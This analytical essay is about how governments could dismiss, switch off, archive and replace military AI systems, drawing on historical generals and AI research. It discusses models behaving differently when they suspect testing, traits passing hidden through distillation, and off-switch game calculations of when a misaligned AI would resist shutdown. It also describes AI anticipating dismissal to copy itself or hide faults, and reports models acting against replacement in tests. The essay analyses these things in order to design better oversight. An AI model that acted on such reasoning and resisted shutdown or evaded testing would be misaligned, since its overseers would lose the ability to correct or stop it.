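That should make a government willing to act on weaker evidence. Suppose a misaligned model would do 1,000 units of harm, and permanently removing the model would lose 100 units of capability. Leaving aside politics and resistance, permanent removal is worthwhile once q, the probability of misalignment, passes 10 percent. Now suppose the government can instead suspend the model while it investigates, losing 10 units, then restore the model if it proves aligned and remove it permanently if it doesn't. The expected loss is 10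 × (1 − q) + 100 × q, and suspension becomes worthwhile when q passes about 1.1 percent. This advantage depends on the investigation reaching the right answer.

The US government has already reversed one removal quickly. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, according to a company statement quoted on the blog of software developer Simon Willison (2026). *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the models returned after 19 days. They came back with new safeguards and changes to access, so customers did not get quite the same deployment they had lost.

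A model's dismissal can be reversed only if somebody keeps its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model that it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that some users value particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and models might conceivably have interests of their own. It also gives a safety reason. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will make such actions less likely.

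The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promise and wrote that it went further than anything he had seen from other AI labs. It may not help a defence ministry, because a model built only for the military could fall outside both of Anthropic's categories, and the promise lapses if the company closes. A government that wants an archive should require one in the contract.

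Anthropic has gone further for one popular model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to software developers on request. It also gave the model a newsletter for its essays, which staff review but do not edit, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. This is much like a general retiring to write a newspaper column. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models.

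Keeping the weights is also risky. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a company should not keep the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model, because an outsider could steal them, or the AI or a related one could smuggle them out. By his argument, a government with a stronger reason to dismiss an AI has a weaker reason to archive it. But deleting the weights makes the dismissal irreversible and destroys evidence that investigators may need to find out what went wrong.

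### Testing a copy before acting

A government can also test an AI in ways that no general would tolerate. It can give a copy of the AI a fictitious order to give up its command and watch what it does, repeating the test thousands of times while the original keeps working. Truman could not copy MacArthur to test him this way. The government can also replay real decisions with the facts altered. In McMahon and Slantchev's account, a general may turn on the ruler once the threat has gone, so testers could show the copy a war that is already won and see whether it still obeys.

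These tests are only useful if the copy behaves in them as it would in a real war, and many models can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could judge whether records of AI conversations came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as the more test-like about 76 percent of the time, and the strongest 89 percent. The newest model from each of the three big companies did better than its predecessors.

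*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured both whether models recognise a test and whether they act differently when they do. Alt gave models innocent-sounding instructions that would cause harm in the scene, such as mixing two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and acid. Every model faced each task in several forms, from saying what a robot should do to controlling a simulated robot arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took the harmful action in 24 percent of the runs where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. The two other models whose full reasoning Alt could read also did less harm when they suspected a test.

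The gap may overstate the effect of suspicion, because suspicion appeared more often in model outputs from runs that needed only a single answer, where models behaved more safely anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have found little connection between models' statements about being tested and their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

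A model may also suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, it identified tests in 45.5 percent of cases. It had mentioned the possibility unprompted in only 2.3 percent. Testers therefore can't assume that a copy was fooled just because it didn't mention a test.

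Test results can also make an AI look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has inferred that nothing there has consequences. A military AI would be safer if it treated every war as real, and testers can encourage this by building scenarios from records of actual operations. Even then, a good result should reduce q only as far as the testers can show that the copy treated the scenario as real.

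### Wallenstein's recall

A dismissal that is easy to reverse may not last. Albrecht von Wallenstein raised a huge army for Emperor Ferdinand II during the Thirty Years' War and helped defeat Denmark. The princes who elected the emperors resented his power and what his troops took from their lands. At Regensburg in the summer of 1630, they pressed Ferdinand to dismiss him, and Ferdinand did, although a Swedish army had just landed on the Baltic coast. Wallenstein retired quietly to his estates.

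In September 1631 the Swedes crushed the army fighting for Emperor Ferdinand at Breitenfeld. By the following spring Ferdinand had given Wallenstein his command back, on terms that historians generally think were more generous than before. Wallenstein drove the enemy out of Bohemia, held off the Swedes near Nuremberg, and fought them again at Lützen in November 1632, where the Swedish king, Gustavus Adolphus, died. Wallenstein then negotiated with the emperor's enemies, for reasons that historians still dispute. In February 1634 a group of officers killed him with Ferdinand's approval.

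By 1632 Ferdinand had lost a battle, but he had learned nothing to show that Wallenstein was safer than in 1630. A military crisis makes any capable commander more valuable, but it doesn't resolve the doubts that led to his removal. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the commander becomes dangerous again as the threat recedes. The fifteen months between Lützen and Wallenstein's murder fit that pattern, though one case with such obscure motives can't confirm it.

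Recalling Wallenstein also took a lot of work. His banker, Hans de Witte, had gone bankrupt and killed himself in 1630, and Wallenstein spent the winter of 1631–32 raising a new army. A unit that still had its old connections to a dismissed AI could restore it in an afternoon. Officers losing a battle would press for its return, and the vendor could ask for better terms, as Wallenstein did.

A government could guard against this by deciding before a crisis what evidence would justify a recall. It could also encrypt the archived weights and divide the key among, say, the ministry, a court and a legislative committee, so that no single frightened official could restore the model. Needing their agreement would delay a recall in an emergency when the AI was both needed and safe. Deleting the weights would rule out a recall altogether, as Ferdinand's second removal of Wallenstein did, but only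 if the government had found every copy.

### Copies out of reach

Finding every copy may be the hardest part of dismissing a military AI. Its weights could be on classified servers, on the laptops of a unit that works without a network, with contractors who have adapted the model for their tools, and in backups. The vendor will have the original. An ally that planned operations around the AI may see no reason to give it up just because another country's defence secretary has lost confidence in it.

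AI companies already spread models across several providers like this in the ordinary course of business. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic restored its own services before customers could use the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Amazon and Google also set their own dates for retiring Claude models, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), so the same model can be retired on several different dates even when nobody is resisting.

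No government can recall weights that a developer has published. TecAdmin recommends open models to businesses because one running on your own server "never gets retired". A ministry that used such a model could stop using it, but former contractors, foreign armies and enthusiasts could keep running it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Axios notes that stricter scrutiny of open models would benefit the two companies, which sell closed ones. Publishing the weights also helps a government, because the vendor can't withdraw the model during a war and outsiders can look for its faults.

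Rivals can also imitate a model they have never possessed by training their own on its answers without permission. Anthropic says it has cut this practice, known as illicit distillation, by more than 90 percent. In separate research, Anthropic suggests that small AI models may be only months from being able to copy themselves onto everyday internet-connected devices.

### Two hundred deployments

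A high success rate is no guarantee of a complete removal. Suppose that an AI has 200 deployments, and that each attempt to remove one succeeds with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The expected number left is

200 × 0.02 = 4,

and the chance that none is left is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 percent.

To have a 95 percent chance of ending all 200, the government would need each attempt to succeed about 99.97 percent of the time.

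If a second sweep also catches each remaining deployment with probability 0.98, the chance that none is left rises to about 92 percent. The real chance is probably lower, because the deployments that survive the first sweep will tend to be hard to find, such as a contractor's forgotten backup or a copy that a unit has hidden because it needs it. Conflicting accounts of where the Pentagon was still using Claude in the autumn of 2026 suggest that even counting the remaining deployments can be difficult.

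The result changes if the attempts are not independent. Suppose that one technician can cut off all 200 deployments from one console, and that this works with probability 0.98. The expected number left is still four, but there is a 98 percent chance that none remains and a 2 percent chance that all of them do. Which arrangement is better depends on the reason for the removal. If the AI is only out of date, four remaining deployments that summarise supply reports hardly matter, and losing control of all 200 would be worse. If it is misaligned, a single surviving file can be copied onto every available computer that can run it, so the government should maximise the chance that none remains. That favours central control, provided that the government trusts whoever controls the console.

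In the rule for removal, any copies of the AI left running count toward R, the expected harm from resistance or an incomplete removal. MacArthur could resist his dismissal by fighting it in Congress, but his removal from Korea was complete because he could not be copied.

### What a successor can inherit

Even if a government finds every copy, some of the old model may survive in its successor. Engineers often train one model on the outputs of another, a method called distillation, because it passes on skill efficiently. After a victory, the plans and assessments that the old model wrote during the campaign would be the obvious material for training the next military AI.

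A trait can pass through text that has nothing to do with it, so removing reckless plans from that material might not be enough. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student", usually another copy of the same original model, on what was left. For comparison, they trained a second student on numbers from a model without the trait. The first student tended to pick up the teacher's preference. They also found the effect for a tendency toward misalignment, and when the teacher produced computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

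Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on small models that anyone can download. The largest effect reported in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) was a preference for Donald Trump. A student built on the Chinese model Qwen named him in about 78 percent of its answers, while the comparison student named him in 0.06 percent. The same procedure had almost no effect on Ministral, a French model. Some of the Qwen students also became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred.

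A trait can also last for several generations. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained chains of ten models, each on numbers generated by the one before. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers mentioned owls every time, the first students 55.6 percent of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1 percent. The untrained model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The researchers picked two of the three teachers because more of those teachers' output passed the filter, so the trait might fade faster in other chains.

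Vo and colleagues then removed the standard instructions that had come before every question in training. The tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the trait, so an inspector who checked only their answers would have missed it.

Researchers seriously disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect fragile. It appeared when the researchers used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model, and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also weakened or disappeared when the instructions in the test differed from those in training. Liking owls is also much simpler than aiming to deceive a general staff, and nobody has shown an aim that complicated passing from one model to another through lists of numbers.

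*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that hidden traits pass from teacher to student most consistently when both derive from the same model, though they can cross between different models if the training material is broad enough. A vendor's own upgrade is therefore the successor most likely to inherit a hidden trait, and also the one dependent units would find easiest to adopt. Buying from another company lowers this risk, though the two companies' models may still share other faults.

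Overseers who distrust an AI may not know which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to detect and block inherited traits without naming them in advance, by looking for changes that recur when a student model trains on different sets of a teacher model's outputs. A ministry could also keep everything the old model wrote out of its successor's training. The successor would then train without the fullest record of how the war was won, and the ministry would need to know what the vendor had already used.

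## How immediate a dismissal by switching off would be

An AI should be much quicker to dismiss than a general because an administrator with the right permissions could stop it in seconds, although stopping the program is only part of dismissing it. MacArthur had to hand over his command to Ridgway, and then he fought the decision in Congress.

### Four moments that can fall months apart

The dismissal of an AI has four moments:

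- the order, when someone with the authority to dismiss the AI does so
- the loss of access, when the AI can no longer receive data or send out instructions
- the end of use, when people stop acting on what the AI produced
- the end of dependence, when units can do the same work to the same standard without it

When an AI is switched off, only the loss of access can be immediate. The order takes a moment to sign, but people must first decide to give it, and they are no faster at deciding about software than about generals. Truman first considered relieving MacArthur in August 1950 but didn't do it until the following April.

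People can keep using an AI's work after they lose access to the AI. If a model planned a set of air strikes before an administrator cut it off, the pilots still have the target list, and some may already be in the air. Somebody has to decide which plans to cancel, and there may be nobody available who could redo them. Leftover copies of the model may also still be running. Dependence on the model usually lasts longest, because people have to relearn the work or get used to another system.

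When federal agencies dropped Claude in 2026, some civilian agencies blocked access at once. The Pentagon took seven months to report that it had stopped using Claude, and it has not reported that its dependence has ended.

### Who can cut off access

If a vendor runs the model on its own servers, the vendor controls whether it stays on. A government that wants it stopped has to ask or order the vendor to act, as the US government did in June 2026 when it restricted access to two of Anthropic's models. If the model runs on government machines, only the government's administrators and the contractors who operate the platform can stop it. Anthropic says this was the case for Claude on classified networks.

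Even when the government controls the AI, somebody has to carry out the order to switch it off. That administrator may work for the unit that most needs the AI, or for a contractor that loses money when the system goes down. A minister who says "we can switch it off" is relying on the administrator to obey.

The US government has been taking over the power to switch off the AI systems it relies on. On 5 June 2026 Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, it tells agencies to use contracts to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they rely on. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a looser rule, that nobody may do these things "without prior approval".

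The difference matters if the AI turns out to be misaligned. Under the looser rule, the vendor could keep an emergency switch and ask for permission to use it if it discovered a fault. Under the stricter rule, the vendor could only warn officials and hope they act.

### Two vendors that cut off an army

The case for the stricter rule draws heavily on the example of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters (2025) that in late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were advancing in the south, Musk ordered his engineers to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official said that the encirclement of Russian troops at Beryslav "stalled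 entirely".

SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors. Earlier in 2025, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." The episode is separate from the better-known dispute over Crimea, where Musk says he refused a request for coverage that had never existed.

According to Reuters, access was lost about as fast as it could be. A signals specialist in the Kherson region said the outage there lasted several hours, while a drone expert elsewhere in the south said hers lasted several days. Ukraine still retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the loss of access did not decide the campaign.

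Ukraine's army still relied on Starlink nearly three years after SpaceX reportedly cut the service. Officials in Kyiv had worked to win Musk over, and by April 2025 the country had received more than 50,000 terminals. When a software fault took Starlink down worldwide for a few hours that July, a Ukrainian commander reported that it was down along the entire front.

The people who lost their connection in 2022 also did not know whether the cause was a technical fault or sabotage. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon, which had few explanations. Soldiers who suddenly lost an AI would be in the same position. Unless their commanders quickly explained the shutdown, competent technicians would assume that the enemy had attacked the system and try to restore it.

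Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had much more warning. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

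By then the unit had apparently moved the calls out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre. It did so within days of the August article, according to a Guardian report that the Irish Examiner ran as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Berger (2025) writes in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* that Israeli military officials told local reporters they had expected the cut, had backed up the data and had lost no operational capability. The officials had good reason to play down the damage, but their account fits the early transfer.

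Microsoft did cut off Unit 8200, but the 50 days between the article and the announcement gave the unit time to make the cutoff matter much less. In both cases a vendor cut off a customer who wanted to keep the service, whereas a government dismissing an AI would be cutting off its own units. The government would want those units to have weeks to prepare, as Unit 8200 did. But if the AI might resist, the government would want it to have as little warning as the troops near Kherson had. It is difficult to warn the units without also warning the AI when they work with it all day.

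### The rule for autonomous weapons

An AI that controls weapons needs a switch that the people nearby can reach. The current version of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in effect since 25 January 2023, requires "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". It also requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

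NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered a review every year after that. The 2023 text remains in force until a new version replaces it. The annual review is new, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025), of the National Defense University, had proposed a revision every two or three years. They also wanted human intervention to be "functionally immediate" and systems to include cutoffs that end a mission. They accepted that human involvement causes some delay, but thought better judgement was worth the delay.

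The directive covers weapons, so it doesn't apply to a model that only drafts target lists for an officer. CSIS considers treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

The military's targeting plans could also change what an off switch has to do. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, according to the doctrine, a human initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

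If a human has to start every action, an officer who loses confidence in the AI can stop it by doing nothing. If the AI starts them, the officer has to notice the problem and intervene in time, so an equally fast off switch gives much less protection.

### When the order cannot arrive

A radio-operated off switch fails when its signal can't get through. Militaries want autonomous drones and submarines partly because these can operate when the enemy jams communications, so the most independent systems will often be the hardest to switch off remotely.

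Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this by barring a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from choosing new targets for itself if it loses contact. An autonomous weapon must finish its engagement within limits of time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or ask for further instructions.

A government could apply the same idea to an AI in command by giving it authority that expires. Suppose its permission to issue orders lasts six hours unless headquarters renews it. Headquarters can then dismiss the AI within six hours, even when the link is down, by not renewing the permission. But an enemy can also dismiss it by jamming the link for six hours. Shortening the period makes dismissal faster, but it also reduces how long the enemy has to jam the link.

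The AI would also need to verify that a shutdown order is genuine, since an enemy would have reason to send a false one. Soldiers have had the same problem. Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought the leaflets announcing Japan's surrender were forgeries. His former commanding officer had to travel there to relieve him in person. Software can verify an order much faster with cryptographic signatures, provided that the keys are secure and the message arrives.

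### Noticing the problem

People don't switch off an AI until they suspect something is wrong. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for developers. According to its August technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents, which it had been running in a cybersecurity evaluation, were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them.

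By that time, nine days had passed since the attack began and a week since it ended. A switch that worked in a second instead of an hour would have shortened those nine days by less than half of one percent. METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. A ministry in the middle of a war might take much longer than OpenAI, which owned the agents, ran them on its own systems and employed people who study this kind of failure.

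Microsoft needed even more time to find out how Unit 8200 was using its cloud. According to Berger, the unit began storing the calls there in 2022, about three years before The Guardian published its report. Smith said that the company does not look at customers' content in such investigations and that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access. The privacy that a military customer demands also prevents the vendor from knowing when to intervene.

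A misaligned military AI would be harder to notice than a break-in. A victim like Hugging Face reports an attack, whereas a slightly slanted intelligence summary looks much like an honest mistake. If the same AI also writes the reports on its own performance, its overseers could take months to suspect it. Every decision it influences in that time adds to H, the expected harm of keeping it, and a faster switch would not reduce that added harm.

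### A commander who sees it coming

Switching an AI off instantly might still deny it the last protection a general has, the chance to resist. MacArthur could have disobeyed Truman's order after hearing it, which a program that has stopped running can't do. This assumes the AI doesn't learn of its dismissal before it is switched off.

Julius Caesar had plenty of warning that he might lose his command in Gaul, because his enemies in Rome had been trying to end it since 51 BC. On 1 January 49 BC the Senate voted that he must give up his army by a fixed date or become a public enemy. Tribunes on his side vetoed the vote, and on 7 January the Senate passed an emergency decree against him. A few days later he crossed the Rubicon into Italy with a single legion. His main opponent, Pompey, was still gathering troops and abandoned Rome within days.

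The Senate had given its order before it was able to take away the army. Nero was more cunning with Domitius Corbulo, his most successful general. In AD 67 he invited Corbulo to Greece in friendly terms, and when Corbulo landed without his legions, Nero ordered him to kill himself, which he did.

Modern dictators seem equally careful about timing. The political scientist Jun Koga Sudduth argued in 2017 that they purge officers when their rivals are temporarily too weak to respond, and avoid doing so when the danger of a coup is greatest, because the purge could itself provoke one. Rulers who had taken power in a coup were especially likely to purge soon afterward, when another coup was hard to organise.

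Sudduth's argument is awkward to apply to AI because a military AI is weakest early on, before it has wide permissions and before units have come to need it, when its overseers have the least evidence about it. A won war would give them plenty of evidence, but by then the AI may control much more. A government can still create a moment of weakness, because administrators take software offline for routine updates and could then choose not to bring the old version back.

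Switching off an AI would be an immediate dismissal only if the AI could not predict it. Truman at first kept his decision to dismiss MacArthur from even his closest advisers. An AI that sorts a ministry's messages and drafts its briefings could read the discussion of its own removal, or infer the plan when it sees a unit testing a replacement. Its overseers would have to plan the dismissal on paper or on a separate network. Otherwise the AI might have grounds to expect dismissal weeks before it was switched off, and in that time it could copy itself, hide faults or make its work harder to hand over.

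### Why an AI might leave its switch alone

A month after MacArthur's dismissal, the mathematician Alan Turing gave a BBC radio talk in which he imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examined when a machine would let people switch it off.

In their game, an AI with a plan can act at once and bypass the human, show her the plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The AI aims to do what is good for her, but it isn't sure whether the plan is, because she can't write down exactly what she wants. Her decision therefore gives it information. If she never makes mistakes, the AI loses nothing by waiting, since she will stop only plans that are bad for her.

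Real people do make mistakes. Suppose that a good plan is worth +10, a bad one −10 and switching off 0, and that the human judges correctly 95 percent of the time. If the AI is 60 percent confident that its plan is good, then

acting = 0.60 × 10 − 0.40 × 10 = 2

deferring = 0.60 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.40 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5.

Deferring is much better here, because the human will catch nearly all the bad plans. The advantage disappears as the AI becomes more confident.

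| AI's confidence in its plan | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

With these payoffs, the AI stops deferring once it trusts its own judgement more than the human's. If it is 99 percent confident in its plans, she would block more good plans than bad ones, even though she rarely makes mistakes. The AI would then bypass her because it believes this would benefit her.

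A record of victory can push an AI over that line. Each success may raise its confidence in its own plans, and each mistaken objection from its overseers may lower its estimate of their accuracy. MacArthur had that experience at Inchon, and it gave him some reason to trust himself over the people in Washington, but two months later his armies were in retreat.

Victory should have little or no such effect on a well-designed AI. The AI in the game is unsure what the human wants, and winning battles mostly shows that its plans work. However brilliant MacArthur's plan for bombing China, he could not have learned from it whether Truman wanted a wider war. An AI that separates whether a plan will work from whether the human wants it can be nearly certain of winning and still defer to the human on whether to fight.

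The fixed 95 percent also makes the example harsher than the original game, in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Under their formula, a human who is wrong 5 percent of the time about a plan worth 10 would be wrong only about 0.3 percent of the time about one worth 20. That assumption is comforting for some decisions but doubtful for war, where people often have to make the most important choices with the least time and the worst information.

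Better information can also make an AI less willing to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI that sees things the human can't may have reason to disable its off switch even if she is perfectly rational. Suppose most plans of one kind fail, so she stops all of them. If the AI has sensor data showing that a particular plan will succeed but can't share it with her, waiting is worth 0 and acting is worth 10. An AI that reads intelligence faster than anyone else would often be in that position.

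A designer could make the AI more uncertain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot has a strong incentive to defer but is too inefficient to be much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of efficiency grows as the AI has more actions to choose from, and a commander has a great many. An army that wants fast decisions will be tempted to buy the system that asks for approval least often.

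"The Off-Switch Game" treats the human's decision whether to switch the AI off as the AI's only source of information about what she wants. The paper notes that if the AI has other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

### An AI with aims of its own

The game assumes that the AI wants what is good for the human. If the AI is misaligned, the result reverses. Suppose its plan is worth +10 to the AI and −10 to everyone else, and the human would wrongly approve it 5 percent of the time. Acting gets the AI 10, while deferring is worth 0.5 on average. A better overseer gives the AI even less reason to defer, since deferring would be worth only 0.1 if the human judged correctly 99 percent of the time. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down.

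Such an AI might still leave its switch alone if it doubted that resistance would work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that their robot could always disable the switch and would lose nothing by doing so, which no real system could be sure of. If resistance succeeds with probability s and failure brings nothing worse than a shutdown, resisting is worth 10 × s. That is better than deferring once s is above 5 percent, so an AI with even a small chance of success would try.

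A government can change that calculation by lowering s, which it can do by keeping the switch on hardware the AI can't reach, under people who don't depend on the AI for their work. It can also give the AI less to lose by accepting shutdown. Suppose an AI that accepts shutdown expects its archived weights to be used again some day and values that prospect at 3. If it resists and fails, it loses that prospect. Deferring then brings 10 in the 5 percent of cases where the human wrongly approves the plan and 3 in the other 95 percent, or 3.35 on average, so resisting is the better choice for the AI only if it succeeds more than 33.5 percent of the time. The number 3 is invented, and nobody knows whether a real AI would value such a prospect at all, so controlling the hardware is the safer method.

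## Whether the AI's capabilities can be replaced

When an administrator switches off a military AI, someone or something else has to do its work. If a substitute can do it nearly as well, the capability lost during the changeover (T) is small, and the AI is no more indispensable than a general with a good deputy.

The same AI may be easy to replace with another model and almost impossible to replace with human staff. Suppose a headquarters uses a language model inside a targeting platform to sort drone footage and draft target lists. It could run another company's model in the same platform, and its staff would see much the same screens as before. It could also replace the whole platform with another vendor's, which would need new connections to every sensor and firing unit. Or it could give the work to people, which would take back the role from AI instead of replacing one system with another.

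### Generals and their deputies

A general can die on any day of a campaign, so he has a deputy who knows the plan, and the army trains other officers who could replace either of them. This preparation also makes dismissing a general less disruptive.

During the Second World War, the US Army relieved 16 of the 155 officers who led its divisions in combat, along with at least five corps commanders, according to an article by the journalist Thomas Ricks quoted in MPR News' *Thomas Ricks on the military's culture of mediocrity* (2012). A senior commander typically had a few months to succeed. Ricks told PBS NewsHour that George Marshall, the Army's wartime chief of staff, thought generalship was so hard that a good number of people would fail at it.

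The 90th Infantry Division began badly in Normandy and changed commanders twice in seven weeks, on 13 June and 30 July 1944, according to the 90th Division Association's *WW2 Commanders, Attachments & Command Posts*. It improved under its third commander, Raymond McLain. Omar Bradley, who led the American army in Normandy, later ranked it among the outstanding divisions in Europe.

Marshall also gave many of the officers he removed another assignment and then a second chance, according to Guillot's review of *The Generals*, Ricks's 2012 book. Samuel Williams lost his post as the 90th's assistant commander that July, and the Army demoted him, but he eventually retired as a three-star general. But most of the dismissed division and corps commanders never returned to command, Armed Forces Journal reports.

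Guillot points out that Marshall had more potential replacements than the Army has today, which probably made it easier for him to dismiss people. But General James Gavin complained after the war that the Army had fired so many division commanders in 1944 and 1945 that it was running short of plausible candidates, according to Weapons and Warfare's *The Marshall system and the new model American general*. The historian Martin Blumenson thought most of the dismissals were unwarranted.

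Few of these men were nearly as famous as MacArthur, so dismissing them did little political damage. Their dismissals are better evidence about T. An army with plenty of trained substitutes can remove commanders mid-campaign and survive removing some by mistake.

### Another model

AI models also have many capable substitutes, and companies keep releasing more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single index of capability. GPT-4 led that index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. By June 2026, another 17 models had taken the lead, and none had kept it for 100 days. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that pace, the leading model would change about four times in the 220 days that the Pentagon took to remove Claude.

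Better models appear about every seven weeks, much more often than armies produce better generals, so a government that dismisses the best model gives up an advantage it would probably have lost within weeks anyway.

Epoch acknowledges that some of these changes at the top are smaller than the margin of error, so a stricter count would show models staying in the lead somewhat longer. Because the index measures general ability, a model that leads it may also be worse than its predecessor at identifying a missile launcher in a blurred photograph. Still, a headquarters that needs a model of roughly the same quality will usually have several to choose from.

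An army could also keep an open model, since no vendor can withdraw weights that have been published. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a larger gap, about seven months, on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly. That figure may be more relevant to an army that mostly wants to interpret images.

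The Pentagon would have particular trouble using this reserve of open models, because many of the strongest are Chinese. Kimi K2.6, from China's Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, whereas OpenAI's older open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 140.8. Overseers who removed an American model for fear of hidden faults would be unlikely to replace it with one from their main military rival. Governments elsewhere are more exposed. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have been between four and 14 months behind. A European ministry that lost access to American models would have to accept a weaker one.

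A dismissed general takes his experience of the war with him. Much less is normally lost when a language model is replaced, because its weights stay the same while it works. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, to see whether they learn from their mistakes. By July there was little evidence that they did. Most of what a headquarters learns while using an AI will therefore be in its saved instructions, its records and its staff's memories, which remain when the model is replaced. A successor could read the old model's notes, at some risk of picking up its faults. If future systems learn on the job, dismissing one after a long war would mean losing much more experience.

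The Pentagon now wants several models available at once. Apart from the dispute with Anthropic, Emil Michael's reason was that any single supplier might fall behind its rivals and leave soldiers with an inferior model. He thought the leading supplier changed every month, or perhaps every week. Vincent reports that Michael also said the models were good at different missions. If so, removing one would still leave some units worse off.

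A contract for a spare model from a second company lowers T only if the Pentagon has already approved the model for the same network and the unit has practised with it. Otherwise the model is as unready to take over as a deputy who has never seen the plan, and approval alone can take months.

An army could solve part of this by changing models on a fixed schedule. Its staff would get used to switching, and removing a model would no longer imply an accusation, which would keep P low. The United States did something similar with its generals in Afghanistan, where it had 11 commanders in 11 years. Ricks thinks this was harmful because a general on a one-year posting had little incentive to take risks to win. That objection is weaker for a model, which has no career, but the staff would still lose some time with every change.

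### Another platform

Replacing the whole platform is harder, although it has happened once in Maven's history. Google worked on the original project but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after its employees protested. Palantir took over much of the work. Maven was then a fairly narrow effort to recognise objects in drone video, and few units relied on it. By the first day of the Iran war, it was helping American forces to strike targets at ten times the rate that had been possible without it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

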